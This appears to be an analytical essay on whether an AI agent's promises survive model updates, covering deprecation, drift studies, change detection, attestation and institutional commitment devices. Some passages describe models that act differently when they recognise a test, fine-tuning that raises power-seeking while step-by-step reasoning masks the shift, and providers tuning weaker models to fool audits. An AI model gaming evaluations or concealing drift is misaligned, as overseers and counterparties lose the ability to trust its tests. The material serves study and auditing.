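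The slowest way to change models is to keep one version until the provider withdraws it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after offering it for 16 months, and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, after 21 months. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's name and scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to retire after 14 months.

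| Developer's policy | Time between changes | Changes per year | Time taken by five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chat-latest | 39 days | 9.4 | 6 months |
| Move to each new main GPT model | 65 days | 5.6 | 11 months |
| Wait until the provider withdraws the model | 12 to 21 months | 0.6 to 1.0 | 5 to 9 years |

At a 15% risk per change, B should accept a horizon of at most five changes. But the risk probably differs between rows, because a developer who waits makes fewer but larger changes. For example, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 is GPT-6.1 Sol, which skips every main model in between. The last row is also a little too favourable, because the replacement will usually be some months old already.

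Notice periods give B some assurance that A's current model will remain available. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. If the provider hasn't announced a retirement, a promise due within the notice period should come due before any scheduled withdrawal. A's developer could still switch models sooner.

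A developer might try to train its own copy of a model to keep promises. OpenAI retires such copies along with the model they came from. From January 6, 2027, customers will be unable to start new training jobs on its self-service platform, so they could not repeat the training there on a successor model.

### The same instructions on a different model

Developers often assume that an agent stays the same if they load its instructions and memory into a new model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this assumption with three open-weight models from different developers. The instructions described an assistant that treated rules as non-negotiable. The memory recorded three times it had resisted pressure to cut corners.

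The test used 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields. The researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a scenario with several options and challenged its choice. Another model judged whether the agent's final decision followed the rules. Each of the three models tested went through every scenario five times in each of four conditions: with the external state, with the same state in a fresh session, without it, and with an added note about the agent's identity. There were 5,760 runs in total.

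| Model | Followed the rules | Effect of the external state | Effect of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 points | +1.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 points | −0.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | +5.8 points | −1.4 points |

Swapping GLM and Gemma changed the compliance rate by 3.3 points, and swapping Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, no more than the variation between sessions of a single model. Switching from either of the other models to Gemma improved compliance, so drift can help the counterpart. The evidence for the 2.5-point difference is thin, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

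The external state improved Gemma's compliance considerably but barely changed that of the other two models. Without it, Gemma would have been the least compliant of the three. A developer who saw the instructions work well on Gemma would have been wrong to expect the same from GLM.

Every model professed strong commitment to the rules in every run, even without the external state. B would therefore learn nothing by asking A's new version whether it takes its obligations seriously. A question about the particular promise might be more informative, but Kang and colleagues did not test one. The added note, which said that the agent's infrastructure had been updated but its identity, values and experience were unchanged, had no statistically significant effect on any model.

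Two models can break the rules about equally often but in different situations. GLM broke them in 6.2% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. The share of runs in which only one of them would fail could range from under 1%, if they failed in the same situations, to nearly 12%, if they failed in entirely different ones. In the second case, switching from GLM to DeepSeek would break 5.9% of the commitments that GLM would have kept, even though the average failure rate would barely change. B needs to know how often the new model fails where the old one succeeded, and can't calculate that from the published averages.

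Even 5.9% is well below the 15% per update assumed for A. The true risk for promises could be higher, because these agents could see the rules throughout and lost nothing real by following them. It could also be lower, because most updates replace a model with a newer one from the same family, while the three models here came from different developers.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

B may assume that A is unchanged because its model still has the same name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) collects cases where this assumption was wrong. In 2025, routing errors at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. Formatting may explain part of that fall, since extra text around correct code can stop it from running.

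Chishti and colleagues ran a small manual test of their own, with 25 prompts and several Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a check for safe encoding. The researchers suspect a hidden change in the service, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper change. An agent learned which of 11 answering strategies GPT-4o preferred, first on one type of task and then on another. In May 2026, what the agent had learned on the first type strongly affected its choices on the second in all eight runs. In June, under the same dated model name, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update.

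That explanation is doubtful, because Liu reached the model through an intermediary that could have sent the requests elsewhere, and the effect returned when Liu repeated the experiment in late June. But the cause may matter less to B than the result. If A's developer buys access through an intermediary, the intermediary too can change A without telling anyone.

These cases concern code, formatting and judgement, not promises. They show that behaviour can change while the name stays the same, but they don't show how often a hidden change would break a commitment.

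### When a promise counts for less

An agent can remember a promise and still break it because something else now matters more. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, deliberately produced this change in priorities in a small synthetic model. The model chose between two community workshops, one of which the organisers had promised to run. It scored each workshop by the number of people who would benefit, plus a bonus if the organisers had promised it. The bonus was about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge.

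With these bonuses, the model should keep an ordinary promise unless the other workshop would help at least 13 more people. Ji then cut the bonus to 2.5 for an ordinary promise and 4.5 for a formal pledge. In one example, the edited model kept an ordinary promise to help three people when the alternative would help five, but broke it when the alternative would help six.

The edited versions of six separately trained models always chose the larger workshop over an ordinary promise when the difference was between three and six people. They chose it over a formal pledge in 83.3% of the cases where the edit should have made them do so. Their accuracy in identifying which workshop carried the stronger commitment stayed at 98.6%, so asking the models what they had promised would not have revealed the change.

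Mild temptations would not reveal the change either. When breaking an ordinary promise would help only one or two more people than keeping it, the model kept it in 91.7% of cases both before and after the edit. To find out whether an update has made A less faithful, B must test A with temptations as large as those A will face on the due date.

This model is far simpler than a deployed agent. Ji could edit the bonus because the design stored it separately in a readable form, and nobody has shown that a large language model stores the importance of promises this way. The experiment still shows that retraining could weaken a promise without damaging the agent's memory or general competence.

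### What a successor inherits

A new model can keep an old promise only if it receives the promise in a usable form. Kang and colleagues describe a test by Goyal and Ray that compared four ways of storing an agent's memory when the model behind it changed. Records with fixed fields transferred reliably. With condensed prose notes, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which. So a table listing the creditor, the service and the due date is probably safer than a paragraph about the parties' dealings.

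An agent can also know about a promise but not treat it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had correctly identified a condition that had to be met before work could continue. They then varied only how that information reached the next agent. When the handover stated the condition directly as a restriction, the next agent always respected it. When the condition appeared only as part of a summary or plan, the next agent often mentioned it as a caveat and then ignored it. A summary could similarly turn "A must deliver to B by Friday" into "B is expecting a delivery".

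Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, tried to prevent such losses when one model takes over a task from another. In their example, a user has confirmed which invoice to pay, and the first model has paid it but not yet sent the receipt. The second model must send the receipt without paying again or choosing another invoice. Their software lists the fixed choices and unfinished obligations before the new model proposes anything, then rejects any plan that does not account for everything on the list.

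With GPT-5.5 taking over from the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, this arrangement completed 70.8% of tasks correctly at about a third of the cost of using GPT-5.5 throughout, which completed 69.6%. An audit found that it had recovered only 62 of 68 obligations to make lasting changes, and the check cannot protect an obligation that is missing from the list. Since the second model had no incentive to abandon the user's task, the result shows how well obligations survive a handover, but not whether a successor will honour one when it has an incentive not to.

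A direct test would have one model make a promise, then replace that model and offer its successor something better than keeping the promise. The original model would face the same choice for comparison. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studies how behaviour carries over when the model changes between sessions of a task. The successor receives each earlier request word for word and a summary of what the previous assistant did. Adding a promise and a reason to break it would turn this design into a direct test. There seems to be no published figure yet for how often a successor keeps its predecessor's promise when breaking it would bring something better. The studies of compliance, forgetting and changed priorities are indirect evidence about that rate.

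If B wants to know how the model that made the promise would have acted, B or someone B trusts must test it before the provider withdraws it. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can then no longer compare it with its successors. The company has committed to preserving the weights, but B cannot use them.

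## Whether the other side can see the change

Journalists and diplomats notice when a foreign country changes its government. But A's developer can retrain a module overnight, and B may find out only when the promised benefit doesn't arrive.

Hidden changes hurt B more than announced ones, even if they are no more frequent. Suppose B receives offers from many agents, all on A's terms. Unchanged agents deliver 90% of the time, and changed agents deliver 20%. If every change is public, B accepts offers from the unchanged agents, gains 5 on each, and refuses the rest. If B cannot see the changes, it must judge every offer by the average across all the agents.

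When 30% of the agents have changed, the average delivery rate is 69%. B accepts every offer and gains an average of 2.9 per offer. If B could tell which agents had changed, it would gain 3.5 per offer received. When 80% have changed, the average delivery rate is 34%, so B refuses every offer, including those from unchanged agents, which would have delivered 90% of the time. An unchanged agent then loses business because other agents have changed, which gives its developer a reason to pay for proof that it is unchanged.

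B may also need to confirm that a change is real, because under leader-specific punishment a developer could try to get a fresh start by renaming the version that cheated.

### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on how well they disclose changes. All nine offered versioned model names and eight published release notes, but the notes covered launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. Only two listed which dated version each general model name currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

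None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety tests. Six also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could be read that way, so B might breach the provider's terms by testing A's model.

Some changes happen outside the model and don't appear in any version list. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in October 2025 in which Grok 4, used through its website, rated a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science anywhere from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, its ratings all fell between 70 and 75. Through the developer interface, the same model's ratings averaged 24.8 both times. xAI documented no new version, though Elon Musk later shared a post about an update to Grok's instructions.

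### Testing from outside

The cheapest tests check for any change in a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible next tokens and tested whether the averages had shifted more than they usually fluctuate. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

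Over more than four months, endpoints from the provider Fireworks changed at a rate of about 2.2 times a year, and those from Chutes about 0.8 times. But only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway, return the probabilities this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by finding prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. A slight change in the model can then change which token it favors, and the difference shows up in the text.

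B cannot tell from these alarms what changed, because either new processors or a retrained module can set one off. To find out whether A still keeps its promises, B has to test that directly, which takes many more trials.

Suppose A's old version keeps 95% of its promises in B's test, and B wants to notice if the new version keeps only 90%. With n independent trials of each version, the standard error of the difference is

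√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10)/n] = √(0.1375/n).

Tests are usually designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power). To meet both standards, the drop must equal 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the false alarm rate and 0.84 for the power. Setting 2.8√(0.1375/n) equal to 0.05 gives about 430 trials per version. For 95% power, B would need about 715 per version.

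| Old version keeps | New version keeps | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 2,310 |
| 95% | 90% | 430 |
| 95% | 85% | 140 |
| 95% | 70% | 30 |

B may not need such precision. It should refuse a single offer only if A keeps fewer than 40% of its promises, and fewer than 20 trials per version would usually reveal a fall from 95% to that level. A five-point drop lowers B's expected payoff by only 0.5 per promise, so the larger test is worthwhile only if B relies on A for many promises.

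If B runs a separate test after each monthly update, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if A never changes. Rewording one question many times doesn't produce independent trials. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that similarity between answers to paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With a threefold increase, B would need about 1,300 trials instead of 430.

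### A change that reasoning hid

Kaplan's study adapts two checks that laboratories use on their scales. In one, the null test, the same version answers every question twice. The true difference between the runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On questions about self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

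The other check uses changes of known size. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. If a test cannot detect the effect of training on a large share of harmful answers, a "no change" result from it is weak evidence that a model has stayed the same.

The table shows how much less often each copy declined to seek resources or influence beyond what its task needed, compared with a copy trained only on correct answers.

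| Harmful share of training | Step-by-step reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged with reasoning on, and the statistics ruled out a hidden shift of more than about 3 points. The same weights showed a 30-point shift when reasoning was turned off. In a separate experiment at the same 75% level, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to reduce the shift from 21 points to 5.

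Under 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer, so the model does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions. One explanation Kaplan offers is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answered when it did not reason.

A could therefore pass B's test with reasoning on and then renege after its developer shortens or disables reasoning to save money. B should test both settings. It should also score promise-keeping separately, because an average over many traits can hide a change in one. In Kaplan's preliminary run, self-interest worsened by about 18 points while the overall score changed by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. These results come from two small models that Kaplan deliberately retrained, and none of the questions concerned promises.

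A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this could make a model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and ordinary prompts produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

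However, the effect on behaviour may be small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance. In Kaplan's study, answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no more than answers to the others, but Kaplan did not study a model deliberately hiding a change. B can reduce this risk by keeping a record of small, real promises, which A has less reason to treat as tests, though few counterparts will have a record of 430 such promises.

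### Readings from inside the model

Someone with access to A's weights can examine its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. Kaplan used a published method that finds a direction in the activations separating responses that show a trait from those that do not, and then measures how far retraining has moved a model along that direction.

When 75% of the training data was harmful, the reading for power-seeking moved 71% as far as it did with entirely harmful training, even though the model's answers with reasoning on hardly changed. But training on correct advice alone also moved the reading, about twice as far as adding the harmful content then did, without making the model behave worse. Investigators therefore need a harmlessly retrained copy for comparison. Even two training runs that were identical except for their random starting point gave readings that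 differed by up to about 20% of the full shift.

B would usually depend on A's developer or model provider for such readings, and would want a reading of promise-keeping instead of power-seeking. B could not rely on asking A instead, because the models that Kang and colleagues tested always claimed to be committed to the rules.

### Proof of what is running

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the string, so B could compare hashes to find out whether A's weights have changed. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that did this.

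B also needs evidence that the model with that hash is the one answering. Trusted hardware can provide it by running software in an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs a report of the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the report is only as trustworthy as the hardware, the list of approved software and the manufacturer's security.

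*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) adds that ordinary attestation covers the software installed on a device, not what the device later computes. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs a statement linking that hash, the input and the standing instructions to each output. B could use this statement to check which model and instructions produced the decision about its promise.

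Most counterparts cannot get such proof yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell suitable hardware but do not offer attested answers through their main model services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such an option. It estimates that providers could adapt existing systems within two to three years if a regulator required it.

Even complete proof that the system had changed would not show B whether the change matters. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation establishes which code is running, not whether that code is benign. Hashes have a similar limit. Rounding the weights to make a model cheaper to run produces a new hash, and so does retraining that makes it renege. B would still need behavioural tests to tell these changes apart. Attestation also cannot show what the developer will load next month, so B needs a fresh report when the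 promise falls due.

### When the name stays fixed

Without a hash, B may have to rely on a model name that the provider says it will not reassign. Anthropic says in its documentation that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, though changes to the software that serves the model may cause minor differences. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared the answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to moral dilemmas in June and August under one such name.

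With reasoning off, the influence of the order of the options fell from 0.176 to 0.091 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The influence of asking whether the model approved or opposed stayed at 0.273. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. The fall in the influence of option order is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, and Huang could not identify its cause.

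A counterpart that tracked only the second measure would have concluded that nothing had changed. If the weights did stay the same, hashing them would not have revealed the change either. B would also have needed attestation of the serving software.

### Audits for substitute models

A provider may also serve a different model from the one it names. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. An endpoint that passes may still switch models later, because resellers do not disclose where they send requests.

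Substitution can be partial. If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, there is a 10% chance that the cheaper model decides whether to keep B's promise. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for such cases by running the named model locally and measuring how unlikely that model was to produce each answer. It first adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

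The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This is a serious gap for B, whose main concern is that one version will be replaced by a similar one. The method also requires the named model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

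*AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers that have only added their own instructions. Its own test instead compares which tools a model chooses to use, and it correctly distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested. A customer checking a bill may want an audit to ignore added instructions, but B should want it to detect them, because a change in instructions may be the realignment that leads A to renege. A dishonest provider can also prepare for an audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that developers can fine-tune a weaker model to imitate the expected answers.

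### Every part and its weight

Even with proof about one part of A, B can still be at risk from the other parts. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) shows how a developer can prove that a safety filter ran when an agent produced a response. From that proof alone, B would not know which model wrote the response or what goals it was following.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a fuller record for agents used by banks, which automatically lists each agent's model version, a hash of its instructions, its tools and the other agents it depends on. When one agent fails a check, the system blocks every agent downstream of it, because an agent can misbehave after a change to a part that its owner does not control. In a simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on the failed agent and left the other ten running.

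For A, the record would have to cover all three modules, their voting weights, the majority rule, the instructions and the tools. A record that left out the weights would fail, because a small change in them can give one module complete control without changing any module's hash.

A's memory is harder to check by hash because ordinary use constantly changes it. B could instead ask for proof that the record of A's promise is still there and that A's software loads it when making the decision. Every legitimate update would still give A new hashes, and B would have to decide again whether A was the same promiser, unless the parties had tied A's identity to a signed contract instead of its weights.

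## Ways to bind later versions

Proof that A has changed helps B only if B gets it before spending its 4. B would be safer if later versions of A could not undo the promise at all. Political scientists and AI researchers have described several devices for this. Before relying on one, B needs to know what it binds, who can undo it and what its drawbacks are.

### Handing the promise to someone else

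A legislature has the same difficulty as A, because the next election may bring in a majority that opposes its laws. In 1989 Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described this danger as coalitional drift, in which a new coalition undoes an earlier one's bargain. The earlier coalition can protect the bargain by handing it to an independent agency that later politicians find hard to control. But the agency's officials may then pursue their own aims, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. Horn and Shepsle argued that guarding against one danger increases the other. Shepsle added in 1992 that if an agency's supporters can supervise it, its opponents can too. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey, however, thought that careful design could reduce both kinds of drift.

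Gersen (2011) argues in *Designing Agencies* that agencies are hard to control because officials usually want something slightly different from what legislators want and know more about the work. If neither were true, an agency would do as its creators wished.

A's equivalent of an agency is a separate agent, the executor, which holds the benefit and delivers it on the due date without input from A's modules. Suppose this cuts the risk from 15% to 3% that an update to A breaks the promise. If the executor never changes, B should accept a horizon of up to 30 updates instead of five. If the executor is updated whenever A is, with a 5% risk each time that it departs from the bargain, the limit falls to 11. If that risk is 15%, the limit is four, and B would do better to rely on A directly.

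These figures assume that A cannot easily take the job back. Lewis (2004) points out in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that theories of insulation often make the same assumption. A coalition protects its policy because it may lose power, but the new majority could also repeal the protection. Nearly 60% of the US agencies created since 1946 had closed by the time of his research, and a change of party in power greatly increased the rate of closure.

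Even so, agencies insulated from the president lasted significantly longer than others. Lewis argues that this was because presidents could not pull them far from what Congress wanted, so Congress had less reason to close them. On this account, an insulated agency survives largely because the people able to abolish it are fairly content with what it does. For the same reason, an executor would be safest if its work suited both A's developer and B.

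A third party can also remove the protection. US law allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving such a reason. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in June 2026. The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents may now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence on the same day.

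The Court, rather than a new majority in Congress, ended the protection for commissioners. When it overturned the 91-year-old precedent that upheld the protection, most independent agencies lost it at once. B should therefore also consider anyone with authority over A and its developer, such as the company that hosts the executor or a court that could order it to stop.

Delegation can also enable bargains that the parties would otherwise never make. *From classical to progressive liberalism* models American populists and liberals in the late 19th century, who both wanted to change policies that favoured business. Reform by statute would have created Powell's commitment problem, because it would have strengthened the populists so much that the liberals could not count on their share of later gains, and no coalition would have formed. Agencies staffed by urban professionals made a coalition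 possible by limiting that shift in power. B might likewise refuse to adapt its systems to A's if doing so would leave it dependent on A, but agree if an independent executor controlled the terms of access.

### Making the promise hard to revoke

A can instead remain responsible for the promise and make it difficult to revoke. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, begin with a trade of votes. One group of legislators wants dams, another wants an agency that will regulate an industry for years, and each votes for the other's project. Once the dams are built, the first group has what it wanted and can join other members to abolish the agency. B is in the second group's position because it does its part before it receives the full benefit.

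Weingast and Marshall argue that repeated dealings do not fully solve the problem, because legislators cannot foresee every event and each knows things about their own voters that others can't check. About a tenth of the members also changed at each election. Congressional committees offer better protection. In their model, only the committee responsible for a subject can bring a bill on it to a vote, so the second group can block repeal if it controls the relevant committee, even when most of the legislature wants repeal. To bring repeal to a vote, the dam builders would have to win seats on that committee and wait until they held a majority. The drawback is that policy responds only to large political changes.

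The closest equivalent for A is a rule that nobody can change the promise without B's signature. That binds A tightly, but B could refuse a reasonable change or charge heavily for its consent.

A milder rule would require all three of A's modules to agree before A revokes a promise. As before, each update replaces one module at random, and the new module has an even chance of opposing delivery. The promise then survives six updates with probability 0.33 under majority rule and 0.84 if revocation must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity also raises the longest horizon B should accept from five updates to 18. The rule works only if delivery goes ahead by default. If A still needs a majority vote to release the benefit, two opposed modules can break the promise by withholding their votes. The developer can also defeat the rule by rewriting it or replacing all three modules.

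A notice period binds A for a fixed time. If revocation takes effect only after 90 days, it cannot affect a promise due in 60 days. For a later promise, notice gives B a chance to stop spending before it has lost the whole 4. Shortening the notice period must require the same notice. Otherwise, the developer could remove the delay and revoke the promise on the same day.

All these rules risk holding A to a plan that no longer suits anyone. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) shows how a rule that makes laws hard to change can be combined with an agency that adapts to events. In one example, policy outcomes lie on a line. One legislator wants an outcome of 0, another wants 2, and both must agree to change the law. The current law produces an outcome of 1.5. In the next period, outside events will move the outcome to 1 or 2 with equal probability unless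 someone adjusts the policy. Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the one they want.

If nobody adjusts the policy, the first legislator expects a total loss of 4.75 over the two periods and the second expects a loss of 0.75. Both do better if an agency keeps the outcome at 1.5, which reduces their losses to 4.5 and 0.5. They cannot get this result by promising each other to amend the law. If events move the outcome to 2, the second legislator will prefer to leave it there and refuse the amendment, and if they move it to 1, the first will refuse.

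An agency with full discretion does not have this problem. Whatever happens, one legislator would like to overrule it, but the other will not consent. The rule that both must agree, which stopped them from adjusting the law themselves, now protects the agency's adjustments. In this example, both legislators would accept any agency whose preferred outcome lies between 1.39 and 1.54.

A could copy this arrangement by letting the executor choose the hours and hardware for the service it owes B, and by requiring all the modules to agree before anyone withdraws that discretion. The model assumes that the agency's aims are known and fixed, so the executor's aims would have to be too. Callander and Krehbiel also find that when legislators can limit the agency's discretion, those who control the agenda use the limits to take a larger share. B should therefore find out which module writes the executor's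 instructions.

### Transparency, arbitrators and automatic devices

Leskelä considers mechanisms that advanced AI systems might use to make commitments to each other when no government can enforce them. The table applies the same questions to four of these mechanisms, with A's case in mind.

| Mechanism | What it binds | Who can undo it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, so that others can read how an agent decides | Nothing by itself, though it exposes present intentions | Whoever retrains the agent | Limits on how developers can design it |
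| An arbitrator, a much more capable system that checks intentions | Nothing by itself, though it exposes false promises | Whoever retrains the agent or controls the arbitrator | A great deal of computing power |
| An automatic device that acts when a condition holds | One action, fixed in advance | Whoever can alter the device or its surroundings | No response to unforeseen events |
| Strategic delegation to an agent with different incentives | The delegate's choices | The principal, by replacing or retraining the delegate | A delegate that does not pursue the principal's own goals |

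Leskelä doubts that the first mechanism will suit systems built like today's, which are about as hard to read as brains. A more capable system might redesign itself to be readable, but it could first secretly arrange something in its surroundings that an inspection of the redesigned system would not reveal.

Several agents of similar ability could build an arbitrator together, so that none of them could secretly bias it. It could be given the power to check promises but not to punish anyone. It is unclear how much more capable than the agents it would need to be. Leskelä notes that researchers still cannot fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator would also have to cost less than the trade it makes possible is worth. A composite agent raises that cost because a certificate of A's intentions expires at the next update, and A must then be examined again. If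 each examination cost 0.5, six updates would use up half of the 6 that B hopes to gain.

Agents might also vouch for each other through intermediaries. Two agents, A and B, may not understand each other, but a third might share many modules with A and have a long history with B. This could take fewer resources than a central arbitrator, but an update to the third agent could break the link even if A and B stayed the same.

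Automatic devices avoid much of this trouble because they are simple. A company that builds a factory it cannot resell shows that it intends to stay in the market. A could put the benefit under the control of a short program that releases it to B on the due date. Because the program never learns, its priorities don't change. Leskelä warns that a clever agent may still arrange the device's surroundings so that the device fails, and that such devices cannot represent most agreements people would want to make.

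Strategic delegation is more flexible. If a company rewards a manager for staying in the market, whatever the profit, rivals have good reason to expect the manager to fight to stay. A's developer could similarly assign delivery to a model trained only to fulfil outstanding promises. B would then need evidence that the developer trained the model this way and that nobody will retrain it. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation where observers can watch, but doubts that anyone could fully separate the negotiation from carrying out its result.

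Most of these mechanisms work better for promises than for threats, because the recipient of a useful promise will help to verify it, while the target of a threat has a strong incentive not to listen. Simple automatic devices are the exception, since they suit destructive threats better than detailed trade agreements.

### A signed contract around a changing model

Two papers from July 2026 attach an agent's identity to a document instead of to the agent's weights. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose that an operator write a machine-readable contract before deploying a robot. The contract lists what the robot is for, what it must never do, which powers it has, who may update it and how others can audit it. The robot's identity is a hash of this contract, so retraining the robot doesn't change it.

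Software outside the model checks the effect of each action before it runs, such as what it would read, change or spend, and blocks anything beyond the contract. The model can learn new skills within those limits, but the operator must sign any change that widens its powers or switches to a new model supplier, and this changes the hash on a public record. B could therefore detect any later amendment by keeping the original hash and comparing it with the record.

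A companion paper, *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to software agents. It proves that the probability of an agent ever exceeding its authority is at most the sum of three risks: that the checking software misjudges an effect, that something bypasses that software, and that someone forges the hash. The sum has no term for what the model has learned. A mistaken rule of its own could make the agent "timid or inefficient", but could not give it more power.

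B has to worry that A will do too little. An agent that does nothing stays within its authority, so the checking software would have no reason to intervene if a new version of A delivered late, badly or not at all. The design also lets the agent narrow its own powers without a signature. A could therefore give up its power to release the benefit, which would make it unable to keep its promise, without breaking any rule in its contract.

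The objection is decisive against promises that depend on skill or effort, such as a promise of good advice. It has much less force against promises not to act, such as a promise never to sell B's data. Some promises of the first kind can be turned into promises that A keeps by doing nothing. For example, A could reserve computing time for B through a program that grants access on the due date, with a contract that forbids A to interfere.

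The scheme also depends on who holds the operator's key. A's developer would normally hold it, and B fears that the developer will change its mind. B could ask for a trustee to hold a second key, so that neither the trustee nor the developer could amend the contract alone. Qin and colleagues acknowledge in *Governable Individuals* that nobody has settled who should govern the operator, and that people who must sign too often will stop reading what they sign. Their guarantee also needs software that can judge every effect correctly. Such software exists for narrow sets of actions, but nobody can build it for everything an agent might do. They know of no agent that has spent its whole working life under such a contract.

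### Promises that belong to a company

The law can bind the company behind an agent without deciding whether two versions are the same agent. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. If agents A and B make a contract this way, retraining A does not release A's developer from it.

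In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal did not decide when a chatbot's statements amount to a contract. The decision is also a small-claims ruling that does not bind other courts.

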